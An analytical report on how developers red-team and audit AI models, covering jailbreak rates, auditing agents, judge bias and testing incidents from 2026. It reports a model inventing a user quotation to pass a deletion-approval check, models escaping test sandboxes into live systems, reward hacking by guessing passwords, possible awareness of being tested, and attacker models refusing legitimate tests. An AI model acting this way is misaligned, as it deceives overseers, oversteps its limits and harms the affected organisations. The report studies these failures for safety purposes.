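To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then used its "latest internal red-teaming attackers" to check that the model had improved. The reruns show whether old weaknesses have come back, and the newer attackers may find others. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures exclude the effect of the separate filters that surround the model.

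The number of tries per request affects how well such a figure predicts a persistent attacker's success. VentureBeat describes a test of the older GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for that model had no equivalent figures.

The same caution applies to Scale AI's tests, which sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models with no follow-up messages. The worst model, whose parameters anyone can download, gave usable help with an attack in response to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer was below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The tests are useful for comparing how models respond to the same fixed set of messages, but Promptfoo's result suggests that a rate below 1% could rise a lot once the attacker can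 reply.

At Google, an internal team attacks Gemini continuously with an automated system, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

### Auditing agents

A jailbreak test has a specific goal, such as getting the shop's PIN, whereas an auditing agent looks for any behaviour that the developer wouldn't want. In Anthropic's audit, an investigator model receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people, and builds the situation around the target. It can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, or connect the target to real tools on an isolated computer. If an approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another. A judge then scores the target on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

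In the evaluation of Mythos 5.1, the ordinary Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge. The other investigator was the version of Mythos 5 without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic published only scores averaged over both investigators, so readers can't tell whether the unrestricted one found more. Separate scores would be worth publishing because they would show how much refusal training limits what an investigator finds.

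Using closely related models in all three roles could also create shared blind spots or lead the judge to favour related models. Mythos 5.1 graded records slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them, and it was the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. Mythos 5, the judge, did not show this bias, but Anthropic would need to correct for it if Mythos 5.1 judged a later model.

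The scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. It also lists situations that the audit covers badly:

- very long tasks, and tasks in which several AI agents work together
- conversations in languages other than English
- tasks that the model can't complete without breaking out of its test environment
- subtle changes in behaviour after a jailbreak
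- simulated settings with flaws that could reveal the test to the target

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of this assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model wrote that the draft was accurate but that the list left out some known gaps, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could measure them. If a behaviour occurred in one of every 10,000 sessions, 4,100 sessions would have only a 34% chance of including it at least once. Investigators can improve these odds by creating situations that provoke the behaviour, but they first have to think of those situations.

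Anthropic found similarly rare behaviour when it monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model got around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a made-up quotation from the user.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless relies partly on the audit to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many situations. The alignment assessment is one of four grounds for this claim, along with experience of earlier models and two arguments about how training works. An audit is better suited to supporting this claim than to ruling out rare failures, because behaviour that appears in many situations should turn up somewhere in 4,100 investigations. The audit could still miss a model that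 recognises it and behaves well as a result, and the *Risk Report* lists awareness of testing among its limitations.

Anthropic has since filled some of the gaps. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, says the company had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far. To find out how much the broader audit still misses, testers would need to plant flaws in its targets, as DARPA did in its software contests.

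### Attackers that refuse to attack

The most capable models often refuse to act as attackers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running Dreadnode's agent had sometimes refused to plan legitimate tests because it judged the tester's goal harmful. Leading models with strong safety training also refused to write attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Dreadnode therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge.

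The agent still succeeded in 85% of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout. One person used it to run 674 attacks, with 68 different goals, in about three hours. But Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence of whether Kimi 2.5 could break the leading models that had refused to act as the attacker.

When an attacker model refuses to attack, the target can look safer than it is. Testers who switch to a less capable attacker should expect fewer successes. On Panfilov and colleagues' curve, replacing an attacker as capable as the target with one slightly behind it lowers the predicted success rate from 31% to 20%. Testers who keep the better attacker but count its refusals as failed attacks also get a lower success rate. If the attacker refuses 30 of 100 goals and succeeds on half of the rest, they would report 35%, although it succeeded on 50% of the goals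 it tried. Neither figure measures how well the target resists attacks on the 30 refused goals, which are likely to include the most dangerous ones.

Developers can avoid this problem because they have versions of their own models without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic used such versions in both its cyber test and its audit. Outside testers usually have to use an open model or train an attacker themselves, as Gray Swan did. Their access to the target is also narrowing. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking filters on, as a security measure. They can therefore test the product as customers use it, but not how the model would behave if somebody got past the filters.

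### Failures that earlier tests had missed

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened during testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

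According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI agent looked through about 141,000 records in the first search but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among those tests. It then ran a simple scan of 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

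In these cases, the dangerous behaviour occurred during testing but the search for it afterwards failed, so they don't show a model passing its tests and then failing with customers. Similarly, an outside tester noticed that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials, then found that Fable 5 had earlier done the same in the same test. A more thorough review of the records would have helped in either case, but a stronger attacker would not have.

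The public release of Fable 5 is closer to a failure in use. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it a model "that we've made safe for general use". The US government then imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique. On 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model had returned with a new filter that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases.

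A case like this can refute a claim that a model is safe, but it doesn't show why the developer made the claim. Anthropic's testers may have missed the technique, or they may have known of something similar and thought the risk acceptable. The case also doesn't show how often testing misses weaknesses, because the public rarely hears about those that testers fixed before release, and never about those that nobody has found. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and even a 1% success rate can be enough for someone who keeps trying.

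Anthropic's training process provides the clearest example of a tester that was too weak. Before using a new training task, Anthropic has a model look for ways to get a high score without doing the work. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic staff noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. They then checked every task that involved operating a computer and found that about half rewarded cheating or had flaws that made it easy. Anthropic says its earlier checks missed this because older, less capable models had done the checking and couldn't find some of the tricks, and because nobody had rechecked the older tasks after the checks improved.

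The cheating carried over to other tasks. When Anthropic gave its models new tasks that began with a login screen and no password, every model tried to guess the password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to make more serious attempts to get around its environment in about 20% of runs. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of the flaws if they get much more computing time and better instructions and tools, though it doesn't say that they catch all of them.
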